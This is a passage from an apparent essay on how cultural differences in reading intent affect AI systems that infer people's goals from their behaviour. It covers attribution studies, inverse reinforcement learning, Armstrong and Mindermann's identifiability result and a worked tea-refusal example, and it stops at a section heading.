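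Thomas Pettigrew called this pattern the "ultimate attribution error" in 1979. He drew on three earlier experiments, including one by Duncan in which White viewers watched a videotaped shove. They tended to attribute the shove to character when a Black man did it and to the situation when a White man did.

Three experiments were limited evidence for such a sweeping name. Taylor and Jaggi had no Muslim participants, so they could not tell whether people generally favour their own group or whether these Hindus held a particular view of Muslims. Group loyalty can't be the whole explanation, since Black children in Sagar and Schofield's study rated ambiguous acts as more threatening when the actor was Black.

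Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found only limited support for Pettigrew's full theory, but he did find its central asymmetry. People attributed good acts more to character when the actor belonged to their own group, and bad acts more to character when the actor was an outsider. They also tended to attribute outsiders' failures to lack of ability and to explain away their successes. This is enough reason to record the labeller's group as well as the actor's. If everyone who labels footage of a minority neighbourhood comes from outside it, the labels may exaggerate how much of the trouble there comes from hostile people.

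### How readily children see hostility

Most of these experiments compare two groups, but in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) followed 1,299 children in 12 groups across nine countries for four years. In the third year, when most of the children were about ten, interviewers read them ten short stories and asked them to imagine themselves in each. In one, the child is walking to school in new shoes when another child bumps them from behind into a puddle. The interviewer asked whether the other child had done it by accident or on purpose, then what the listener would do about it.

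| Group | Stories read as hostile | Stories answered with retaliation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zarqa, Jordan | 54% | 19% |
| Durham, USA (Black) | 48% | 10% |
| Naples, Italy | 46% | 13% |
| Rome, Italy | 46% | 15% |
| Durham, USA (Hispanic) | 43% | 4% |
| Chiang Mai, Thailand | 39% | 9% |
| Durham, USA (White) | 38% | 4% |
| Medellín, Colombia | 38% | 7% |
| Kisumu, Kenya (Luo) | 38% | 28% |
| Trollhättan and Vänersborg, Sweden | 32% | 3% |
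| Manila, Philippines | 29% | 5% |
| Jinan, China | 17% | 3% |

These figures are about as close as psychology comes to measuring the prior for hostility in different places. When a story gives no clue to the other child's intention, the listener can rely only on what they already expect of other children. The children in Zarqa saw hostility more than three times as often as those in Jinan.

Bayes' rule illustrates how such a gap could affect a classifier. Suppose one system uses the Zarqa figure as its prior and another uses the Jinan figure, and both observe a shove of a kind that hostile children give three times as often as clumsy ones. The first system calculates a 78% probability that the shove was hostile and the second calculates 38%, so they reach opposite conclusions even though they make the same assumptions about how hostile and clumsy children shove.

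Children also said they would retaliate more often when they thought the act was deliberate (19.6% of the time) than when they thought it was an accident (3.7%). Dodge and colleagues found this link in all 12 groups. But groups that read intent similarly could respond very differently. Luo children in Kisumu saw hostility about as often as White children in Durham but chose retaliation about seven times as often. Children in Manila rarely saw hostility, but they and their mothers reported relatively high levels of aggressive behaviour.

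The word "bias" in the paper's title suggests that children with high scores were mistaken. The study can't establish that, because the children in the stories were imaginary and had no real intentions to check. Children in Zarqa may see more hostility because more of the shoves they receive are deliberate. A prior learned in one playground could be accurate there but badly wrong in another. Dodge and colleagues suggest that vigilance may develop in response to real threats. They also found that children who were more aggressive in the second year saw more hostility in the third, perhaps because others had begun to hit back.

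The differences may also come partly from the method. Children had to choose between "accident" and "on purpose" and couldn't answer that they didn't know. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* reported that just over two thirds of Brazilian four-year-olds saw hostile intent, and suggested that a closed question about whether a character was mean might have inflated the figure. The groups also don't represent whole countries. The three groups in Durham ranged from 38% to 48%, while Naples and Rome had the same result, although Dodge and colleagues had separated them because of organised crime in Naples.

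The biggest gap in the evidence for a system that watches strangers is that every story was about a peer. Children might judge outsiders differently, so that a child in Jinan who gives classmates the benefit of the doubt is wary of a foreigner, or a child in Zarqa who suspects classmates is gracious to a guest. Taylor and Jaggi's experiment gives reason to expect such shifts. Dodge and colleagues say that their findings do not address violence between groups, so the percentages in the table don't show how people from one of these places would interpret the actions of people from another.

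### Blame is a poor measure of intention

Labellers often judge whether an act was bad, abusive or threatening. Designers can safely treat those judgements as evidence of what the actor intended only if the labellers all give intention the same weight.

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. Each participant heard four stories, one each about someone hitting another person, poisoning a well, taking a bag and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how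 much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. They were 20 times as high for theft, seven times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Among the Hadza, it made little or no difference to judgements of theft and poisoning.

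A second set of stories dealt with excuses for hitting someone. Participants everywhere were more lenient towards a man who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In another story, a man hit someone because he thought he was breaking up a fight, when the two people were only playing. His mistake counted strongly in his favour in Los Angeles but not at all on Yasawa. Nobody was more lenient towards a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that this would toughen him up. Labellers can therefore understand that an actor meant well and still condemn the act.

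In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Sperber, 2016), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that "bad person" or "punishment" means the same thing in ten societies, or is close enough in meaning for researchers to compare the ratings. The Yasawans had given nearly the same mild ratings to every wrong in the first set of stories. He suggested that they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved people who did not know each other, which is rare on Yasawa, and earlier fieldwork had found that villagers there considered it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from neighbours.

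H. Clark Barrett, who also led the arrowhead experiment, replied that he and his colleagues had deliberately given up local detail to get data they could compare across many places. He conceded that differences in how people interpreted the stories might account for some or even all of the variation. Thom Scott-Phillips, another commenter, asked how Barrett and his colleagues could then state in their abstract that moral judgements themselves vary.

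Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale can't explain everything, because Yasawans did judge self-defence and necessity more leniently than other violence. They used the scale to make distinctions that mattered to them. His broader objection is harder to answer, because with about 32 people per society, only about 16 on average heard any one kind of wrong in its deliberate or motivated form. That is too few to work out how a community interpreted a particular story. The claim that intention counts for less on Yasawa than in Los Angeles is therefore plausible but unproven.

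Both Barrett's and Sperber's explanations, however, are a problem for someone collecting labels. If Yasawans care less about intention, their blame ratings are weak evidence of what the actor intended, and if they understood the scale differently, the ratings are weak evidence of anything. In both cases, it's better to ask separately what the actor was trying to do and how bad the act was.

### Asking the person who acted

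Whether an observer labels an act as aggressive depends on both the act and how the observer usually explains such acts. A system trained on the labels learns both and can't separate them. More labellers from the same community won't help, because they tend to explain acts the same way. Trainers can teach people to explain acts as members of the actor's culture do, but a designer still needs something to check the results against.

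People who label hundreds of clips an hour have little attention to spare for each, which may make them rely more on their culture's usual explanations. Morris and colleagues expect this reliance to increase when people are busy or want a quick answer. They cite a comparison of newspaper articles from the United States and Hong Kong, in which the two sets of writers differed more when the event was less important.

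A designer can check observers' labels against the actors' own accounts, which may include facts that observers lack, such as the lawyer's duty to his client or a driver's expectation that his passenger will insist on paying. If observers call a set of acts hostile and most of the actors describe an ordinary local courtesy, the designer has found a likely misreading. The designer has to compare the accounts act by act rather than shift every observer's label towards circumstances, because Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis found little support for the old idea that people generally explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character.

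Actors' accounts can also be unreliable. Dodge and colleagues asked mothers and children separately about the same child's aggression. The two reports from the same year correlated at only 0.30 to 0.35, so one accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other. Mothers don't see everything that happens at school, and children may play down their fights. We can't tell from the correlation which report was closer to the truth.

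Some actors have reason to lie about their intentions. A boy who pushed a classmate on purpose will probably call it an accident if a teacher asks. In other cases the answer follows convention. An Iranian taxi driver who has just refused the fare would probably repeat the refusal if his passenger asked whether he meant it, though he might be frank with a researcher afterwards. Barrett and colleagues also note that some Pacific societies discourage people from speculating about others' reasons in certain contexts. A labeller from such a society might decline to name a motive out of politeness, and a designer would be wrong to record that as uncertainty.

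Honest people can also misreport their own thoughts. In an experiment described by Nisbett and colleagues, participants read about a kind, religious student who was late to deliver a sermon when he passed a man asking for help. Koreans and Americans who did not know what happened next both put the chance that he would help at about 80%. The researchers told other participants that he had walked past, and asked how likely they would have thought he was to help. The Americans still answered about 80%, but the Koreans answered about 50%. Knowing the outcome had apparently changed what the Koreans believed they would have expected. A designer who interviews people after a bad outcome may therefore collect explanations influenced by that outcome, more so in some cultures than in others.

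It helps to ask the actor about the act soon afterwards, in private and with an open question, before offering any list of motives. Later behaviour can help decide between the actor's explanation and the observers', as it did when Koutlaki's lender finally took the money he had sworn he did not want.

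## Choosing the assumptions that link behaviour to goals

An actor's later behaviour can settle a single case, but even complete data on behaviour may not settle every case. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines the best data anyone could have, a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that using this table to work out what the person wants is still a wide open problem, even with unlimited computing power.

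The table would predict an Iranian taxi driver perfectly. It might show, for example, that he waves the fare away on 85% of rides. But an assistant that handles payments has to know whether he wants to refuse the money, and that information isn't in the table. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine also needs an account of where their behaviour departs from their wishes, which the behaviour model has to supply.

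Simple behaviour models can work well when the task is narrow. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano expects a simple model of error to be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

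Even with the right behaviour model, we can't fully determine what someone wants from what they do. If we add 10 units to the reward for arriving somewhere and subtract the same amount, adjusted for the delay, at the next step whatever the person does there, their choices stay the same because they always lose the bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of behaviour can rule out such changes. Economists get round this problem by fixing the value of one action in advance. Rawat and Rust cite a study of serial fiction readers in which the researchers set the value of quitting to zero.

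The value of doing nothing can depend on custom, though zero may seem a natural choice. Suppose that leaving an offered cup of tea untouched causes a guest 2 units of embarrassment in one country and none in another. A designer who sets the value of leaving the tea to zero in both countries will overestimate by 2 units how much guests in the first country like tea.

### Why any reward fits any behaviour

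A designer who doesn't know the right behaviour model has a much bigger problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The person's policy π is what comes out when the planner acts on the reward function:

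$$p(R) = \pi$$

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the policy π and how the environment works. It only has to divide π into a planner and a reward function. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. They do this in one line, by choosing a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, the taxi driver would wave the fare away whether he wanted money, solitude or rain.

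Watching him in more situations doesn't help, because π already covers every situation. In terms of probability, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The machine can't calculate this until someone supplies *P*(*p*), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour.

Scientists with too many explanations usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy. For the driver, the pairs look like this:

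| Pair | What the driver wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0) | Nothing at all | He follows π regardless of what he wants |
| (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>) | To do exactly what π prescribes | He picks the act with the highest immediate reward |
| (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>) | To avoid doing what π prescribes | He picks the act with the lowest immediate reward |

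Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. None of them gives a believable account of the driver, but all of them are simple. Any pair that fits π can generate π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs need only that program and a few extra instructions, so their length is close to the minimum.

Excluding the degenerate pairs still leaves a reversed version of every sensible one. Suppose that the driver wants his fare and is good at getting it. Define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that

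$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed driver wants to lose his fare and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that. He behaves exactly like the sensible driver, and his program is only a couple of minus signs longer. The same ambiguity arises in threat detection, where a person who means well and acts competently behaves just like one who means harm and always picks the least harmful act.

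One step in the argument against simplicity is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

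Critics object that a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, just as the true laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate everything physicists observe. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the proof that any reward fits any policy. It also gives a designer little help, because the shortest program for someone's behaviour might not separate the person's wishes from their ways of pursuing them.

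A good fit to the data doesn't show that the assumptions are right either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a Boltzmann-type model can explain any policy that gives every action some chance. If the driver refuses 85% of the time and β is 1, the model fits perfectly when refusing is worth 1.73 units more to him than accepting, which, taken literally, means he would rather not be paid.

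### What a designer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer has to make normative assumptions about what counts as a wish or a mistake. They give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Her call fits both explanations, although they give her opposite goals. In practice, we would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting what we saw would already involve many assumptions about her.

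Interpreting conventions also requires normative assumptions. The driver may avoid looking rude because he values courtesy, in which case an app that pays him automatically deprives him of something. Or he may find the ritual a nuisance and be glad to skip it, though he would still wave the money away. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that standard reward functions leave out why a person values something. A system that sees a woman get a flu vaccination may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and miss that she wants to avoid the flu. Similarly, a system might learn that the driver likes refusing money without learning whether he does it for its own sake or to be thought polite.

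In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many such assumptions a designer would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, whether a statement such as "people are at least weakly rational" or an instance of bias marked as such. With these, a system can begin to interpret everything people have written about wishes and mistakes, including psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, wishes, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the system makes large errors wherever it has no labels.

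Developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of such writing, which may put those models closer to the optimistic scenario. But the models that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested on Persian etiquette scored about the same as non-Iranians, so models may mainly pick up the assumptions of the communities that wrote most of the text.

### Whether the argument depends on culture

To support their conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians and work by Nisbett and colleagues as evidence that people in different cultures disagree about what is reasonable. If two observers could know a person's entire policy and still divide it differently into a planner and a reward function, the division would contain information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any chosen planner and reward function would partly reflect the cultural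 background of whoever chose them.

The theorem and the results about degenerate and reversed pairs don't depend on this step. The theorem's proof doesn't involve observers, so the theorem would hold even if everyone explained behaviour in the same way. The conjecture also has other support, because people within one culture disagree too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

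The cultural evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because the conjecture is about observers who know the same policy, but most of Miller's participants explained the behaviour of their own acquaintances. Observers who have seen different behaviour can disagree even if behaviour fully determines the right answer.

Disagreement also doesn't imply that anyone has made an error. The lawyer who left an injured passenger at a hospital could have been both ambitious and bound by duty, so the American and Indian explanations of his conduct might each be partly right. When two explanations conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't reveal which. De Font-Reaulx treats what a person values as a psychological fact. If he is right, the theorem shows that behaviour alone can't establish this fact, but one account of it can still be better than another.

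Armstrong and Mindermann therefore explain how an observer's culture can affect an inference, but they don't show that the inference will be wrong. An observer misreads someone when the assumed planner differs from the person's real one in a way that changes the inferred goal. To detect a misreading, a designer has to compare the assumed planner with the real one, because comparing observers can only show that they disagree.

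### What each behaviour model can represent

The simplest behaviour model is optimality, which assumes that people always choose the best action available. It can represent a strict custom, such as taking off one's shoes before entering a Japanese home, as a penalty for keeping them on. But we can't infer the size of that penalty, because someone who never breaks the rule behaves the same way whether breaking it would be slightly awkward or unforgivable. The model also can't represent a looser custom such as taarof, which even native Persian speakers followed only about four times in five. An optimal person would do the same thing every time in the same situation, unless the options were equally good.

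Boltzmann rationality allows for this variation. If most visitors in a town bring their host a small gift and some don't, the model can treat the gift as moderately valuable to the visitor. It can also be used for communities where people are more consistent, or less consistent, than the designer assumed. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong assumption about a person's randomness only rescales the inferred reward. If the true β is 1 and the system assumes 2, every inferred value is half its true size, but the order of preference stays the same. This holds only if the system can scale rewards freely. An assistant that compares a fixed list of goals can't, which is why a high β made the outsider's mistake about the taxi driver worse.

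Boltzmann rationality can't represent ritual refusal if the designer gets the consequences wrong. The outsider valued accepting the fare at 5 units and refusing it at 0.25. The worse of two options can never have a probability above 50%, so no value of β fits a driver who refuses 85% of the time. The closest fit sets β to zero, which treats the driver as choosing at random. To represent the custom, the designer has to add the passenger's insistence and the penalty for seeming rude.

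#### False beliefs

Reddy and colleagues assume that people act sensibly given their own beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. They first observe a person performing tasks whose goals they already know, and find the beliefs that would make the person's actions most sensible. They then use these beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

They tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The method found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, and adjusted their commands so that the spacecraft moved more as they expected. With this help, the players landed successfully more often, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

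A guest who grew up finishing every plate might visit a home where the host refills empty plates. He keeps eating because he expects the meal to end when his plate is empty. A system that assumes he understands the custom would conclude that he wants more food, whereas a false-belief model could recognise that he is trying to stop.

The model could not represent a person who turns down water on a hot day while fasting for Ramadan. She knows the water would quench her thirst, so no false belief explains her refusal. If the system's list of goals includes quenching thirst but not observing a religious duty, it may infer that she thinks the water is unsafe.

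A system that attributes false beliefs to people can also infer the right goal for the wrong reason. Suppose its designer wrongly assumes that Iranian passengers take a driver's refusal of payment at face value. The system could still infer that the driver wants his fare, by treating his correct belief that passengers will insist as a mistake. If it then corrected his actions as in Lunar Lander, it would accept the money at once and make him look rude.

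The method depends on tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues also tested an algorithm that tried to learn goals and beliefs together, and it did much worse, which they relate to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A designer studying customs would need some cases where people's goals are already clear. The method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that this and several similar approaches treat the person's policy as fixed, which would be wrong for a migrant who is still learning local manners.

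#### Different concepts

Rane and colleagues consider people who overlook some feature of a situation, such as the coffee buyer who didn't realise that she could walk through an unlocked building. Their model infers the person's reward function together with her simplified picture of the situation:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Here ζ is the observed behaviour and *T̃* is the person's beliefs about how actions lead to results. The false-belief model has much the same mathematical form, but Rane and colleagues focus on beliefs that leave something out.

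A system that explains unexpected behaviour by gaps in a person's knowledge could represent a visitor who takes the seat a household reserves for its eldest member because he doesn't know that seats have ranks. It would infer that he wanted to sit down, whereas a member of the household might see disrespect. The system could not represent a guest who knows the ranking and takes the lowest seat out of modesty, expecting the host to move her to a better one, because her choice doesn't come from a gap in her knowledge.

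The designer also has to know in advance what people might overlook, and one who has never heard of ranked seats won't include them in the model. Rane and colleagues wrote the relevant feature into their model by hand and acknowledge that this would not be enough in real settings, which contain countless features.

#### A mistaken list of options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a system is wrong about what else a person could have chosen. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches his eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes he considered both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

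A choice-set model can represent customs that keep people from considering some options. Consider a son who runs his family's shop in a village where nobody would think of leaving a family business. A system that assumes he compared shopkeeping with every job in the nearest city will overestimate how much he likes shopkeeping. It can avoid that mistake if it knows which options he considered. But a choice-set model can't explain why a guest who wants tea says "no" to the first offer, because the guest did consider saying "yes", and knowing that doesn't help the system work out what "no" means.

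Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot learning a person's preferences from their route across a grid containing lava. They tested several kinds of mistake in the robot's list of routes the person could have taken. The results were worst when the list included a better route that the person didn't have and left out others that the person did have. In one case, the person had only bad routes and took the one that touched slightly less lava. Every alternative on the robot's list was shorter and touched less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked both long routes and lava, when in fact they disliked both.

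The simulations suggest that a designer should assume too many options rather than too few. A robot whose list contained all of the person's options plus a better one lost 0.23 units of reward on average compared with a robot that had the correct list. In the worst kind of mistake, where the robot's list and the person's list each contained options missing from the other, the average loss was 2.06 units, although a few extreme cases accounted for much of this. But the mistake in the peanut example is also assuming too many options, so a longer list is safer but can still lead a robot to misread what someone wants.

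Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. This requires that the person would make the same choice from either list, and that the robot is as likely to have the longer list as the shorter one. Conventions are unlikely to satisfy the second condition, because a designer from the city who doesn't know what villagers consider unthinkable will make the same mistake about every village shopkeeper.

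#### Combining the models

A designer could combine all these models and use data to choose between them. But each added model allows more goals to explain the same act. The fasting woman might be avoiding the water because of duty, fear of contamination or a belief that she isn't allowed to drink. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explores whether a system could learn people's biases from data instead of having a designer specify them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this approach promising, but it still starts from an assumption, for example that people are close to noisily rational.

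### How far shared assumptions reach

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people regularly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. De Font-Reaulx identifies one likely candidate, the assumption that people want many things as a means to other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens health and he has good reason to think that the cousin values health.

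An experiment by Rane and colleagues gives this reply some support. They showed 100 people the routes of simulated walkers, some of whom didn't realise they could pass through certain gaps. Participants identified the walker's preferred destination 98–99% of the time in three scenarios and 70% of the time in the hardest, where the walker usually couldn't see a way to reach that destination. However, the instructions had explained that walkers might miss the gaps and would always choose their favourite destination if they thought they could get there. Participants therefore had the right model of the walkers' behaviour in advance, and still misjudged the hardest scenario 30% of the time.

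De Font-Reaulx's example works because a scorpion's sting is harmful everywhere, whereas refusing money leads to payment only where the other person knows to insist. An observer from elsewhere may share the driver's wish to earn a living and his ability to reason about means and ends, but still misread him because they don't know what his refusal leads to. Armstrong suggests that people interpret others largely by projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto them. If so, they should interpret people with different customs less accurately, and their mistakes should tend towards what the same act would mean at home.

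People can probably learn at least some of the assumptions they lack, since the differences Miller found between Chicago and Mysore emerged only after childhood. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because a child who learns from what adults say must already have some idea of what they mean. It also suggests that a designer doesn't need a new theory of mind for every culture. The designer can start by assuming that people mostly act sensibly given what they expect, then learn in each culture how others will respond to an act and what would seem rude. For example, an outsider who knows that the passenger will insist can easily understand the driver's refusal.

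## Calculating how far a wrong assumption distorts the inferred goal

An outsider who doesn't know that the other person will insist can become almost certain of the wrong answer. The size of the error depends on the numbers in the behaviour model. The example below uses invented figures.

A household robot offers a guest tea, and she says no. Beforehand, the robot gave a 50% chance that she wanted some. Its designer took refusals at face value: in this literal model, guests who want tea refuse it 10% of the time and guests who don't want it refuse 90% of the time. But the guest comes from a community with ritual refusal, where the true figures are 95% and 98%. Under the literal model, Bayes' rule gives

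$$P(\text{wants tea} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.10$$

With the true figures, the probability that she likes tea is 0.49, so her refusal should hardly have changed the robot's estimate. If she visits three times and refuses a single offer each time, the probability is 0.001 under the literal model and 0.48 under the true one.

A local host would have offered again on the same visit. Suppose guests refuse the second offer at the same true rates as the first, but convention allows them to accept the third. Guests who want tea then accept 90% of the time, and guests who don't want it accept 20% of the time, perhaps to please the host. The literal model still uses 90% and 10% for these rates.

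| What the robot observes | Literal model | True figures |
|---|---:|---:|
| One refusal | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| One refusal on each of three visits | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Two refusals, then acceptance of the third offer | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Refusal of all three offers on one visit | 0.001 | 0.11 |

In the third row, the robot is still 90% sure that the guest didn't want the tea, even though she is drinking it. In the literal model, her acceptance cancels only one of her two refusals.

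### Why more visits don't help

We can work out how far an average visit moves the robot's estimate. Each observation multiplies the odds that she wants tea by a ratio of likelihoods, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. For a guest who wants tea and gets one offer per visit, the average change under the literal model is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx -1.98$$

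On a typical visit, the odds fall by a factor of about seven. She accepts one first offer in 20, which is far too few to offset the refusals. With the true figures, the average change is about +0.016, which has the right sign but is so small that the robot would need roughly 180 visits to become 95% sure that she wants tea.

With enough data, Bayes' rule favours the goal whose predictions are closest to the observed behaviour, even if no goal predicts it well. This guest refuses 95% of first offers. The literal model predicts a refusal rate of 10% for guests who want tea and 90% for guests who don't, so the system infers that this guest doesn't want tea. More visits make the estimate of the refusal rate more precise but don't change that inference.

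The literal model is also right about guests who really don't want tea, so a designer who tested it mainly on them would see nothing wrong.

### Whether a nearly right model is good enough

The literal model was badly wrong about guests who want tea. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether smaller errors in a model of someone's behaviour lead to smaller mistakes about what that person wants. They represent what the person wants as one or more numbers, θ, and the system chooses the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable. They measure the behaviour model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

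In any task with a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour can be as close as we like to the assumed model, in every situation and for every possible reward, and the system can still infer θ with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with a high θ like high numbers, so when someone picks 1, the system infers that their θ is close to 1. But this person's θ is close to 0, and they picked 1 because they greatly overvalue a very narrow range of numbers around it.

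Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's quirks have to fall exactly on the actions in the data. Under stronger assumptions they prove a reassuring result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred and true θ. On the right, the KL divergence compares the person's real policy π* with the assumed policy π̃, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the behaviour model also halves this limit on the error in the inferred reward.

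The result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. For instance, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a three-by-three grid on which moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

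They then tested the idea in simulations of small grid worlds, where a person could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a nearer reward. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The system had to infer how much the goal was worth to the person. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, small errors in the behaviour model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

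The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the system had to infer which landing pad position the player was aiming for. The simulated players misjudged their thrusters or were still learning the game. Ten real people also played, and they tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then blended it in growing proportions into a model of near-perfect play. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the blend came closer to the real players' behavior.

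These tasks have an advantage over ritual refusal because the player's goal affects the data the system receives. Even a clumsy player flies differently when aiming for a pad on the right than when aiming for the middle.

### When the act hardly depends on the wish

Does ritual refusal meet the log-concavity condition? It can. Let θ run from 0 for a guest who doesn't want tea to 1 for a guest who does, and suppose that the log-odds of accepting a first offer rise in a straight line between them. A guest who wants tea more is then always slightly more likely to accept, and the condition holds with

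$$c = \min_\theta\; b^2\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability of accepting and *b* is the total rise in the log-odds. For the true figures, *b* is about 0.95 and *p* is as low as 0.02, so *c* is only about 0.018. The bound then allows a squared error of up to 114 times the KL divergence. The largest squared error possible on this scale is 1, so the bound tells us nothing unless the divergence is below about 0.009.

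Suppose the designer learns about ritual refusal and replaces the literal refusal rates with 92% for guests who want tea and 95% for guests who don't. Both are three percentage points too low. For a guest who wants tea, the KL divergence is about 0.007, compared with 1.99 for the literal model. But *c* in the theorem must hold for both the real and the assumed behaviour, which makes it 0.012 here. The limit on the squared error is then about 1.17, which allows the system to be completely wrong.

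In this case, the system predicts that guests who don't want tea will refuse it 95% of the time. Guests who do want tea actually refuse it that often, so after enough visits the system will infer that they don't want it.

If the convention were so strict that everyone refused equally often, *b* and *c* would both be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. It also wouldn't apply if guests who craved tea refused more firmly than guests who would just enjoy it, to avoid looking greedy. The probability of refusing would then fall and then rise as the wish grew stronger, much like the probability of moving up in the three-by-three grid.

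Gradually correcting the assumption also helps less here than it did in Lunar Lander. Suppose the designer blends a growing share of the true figures into the literal ones. With plenty of data, a system choosing between the two goals would keep misjudging guests who want tea until the true figures made up more than 95% of the blend. A system that instead estimated, on a scale, how strongly a guest wants tea would start to improve only once their share reached about 63%.

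This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' warning that anyone who relies on the bound when its condition fails risks "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". Ritual refusal adds the danger that the condition can hold while *c* is too small for the bound to be useful.

### Which errors do no harm

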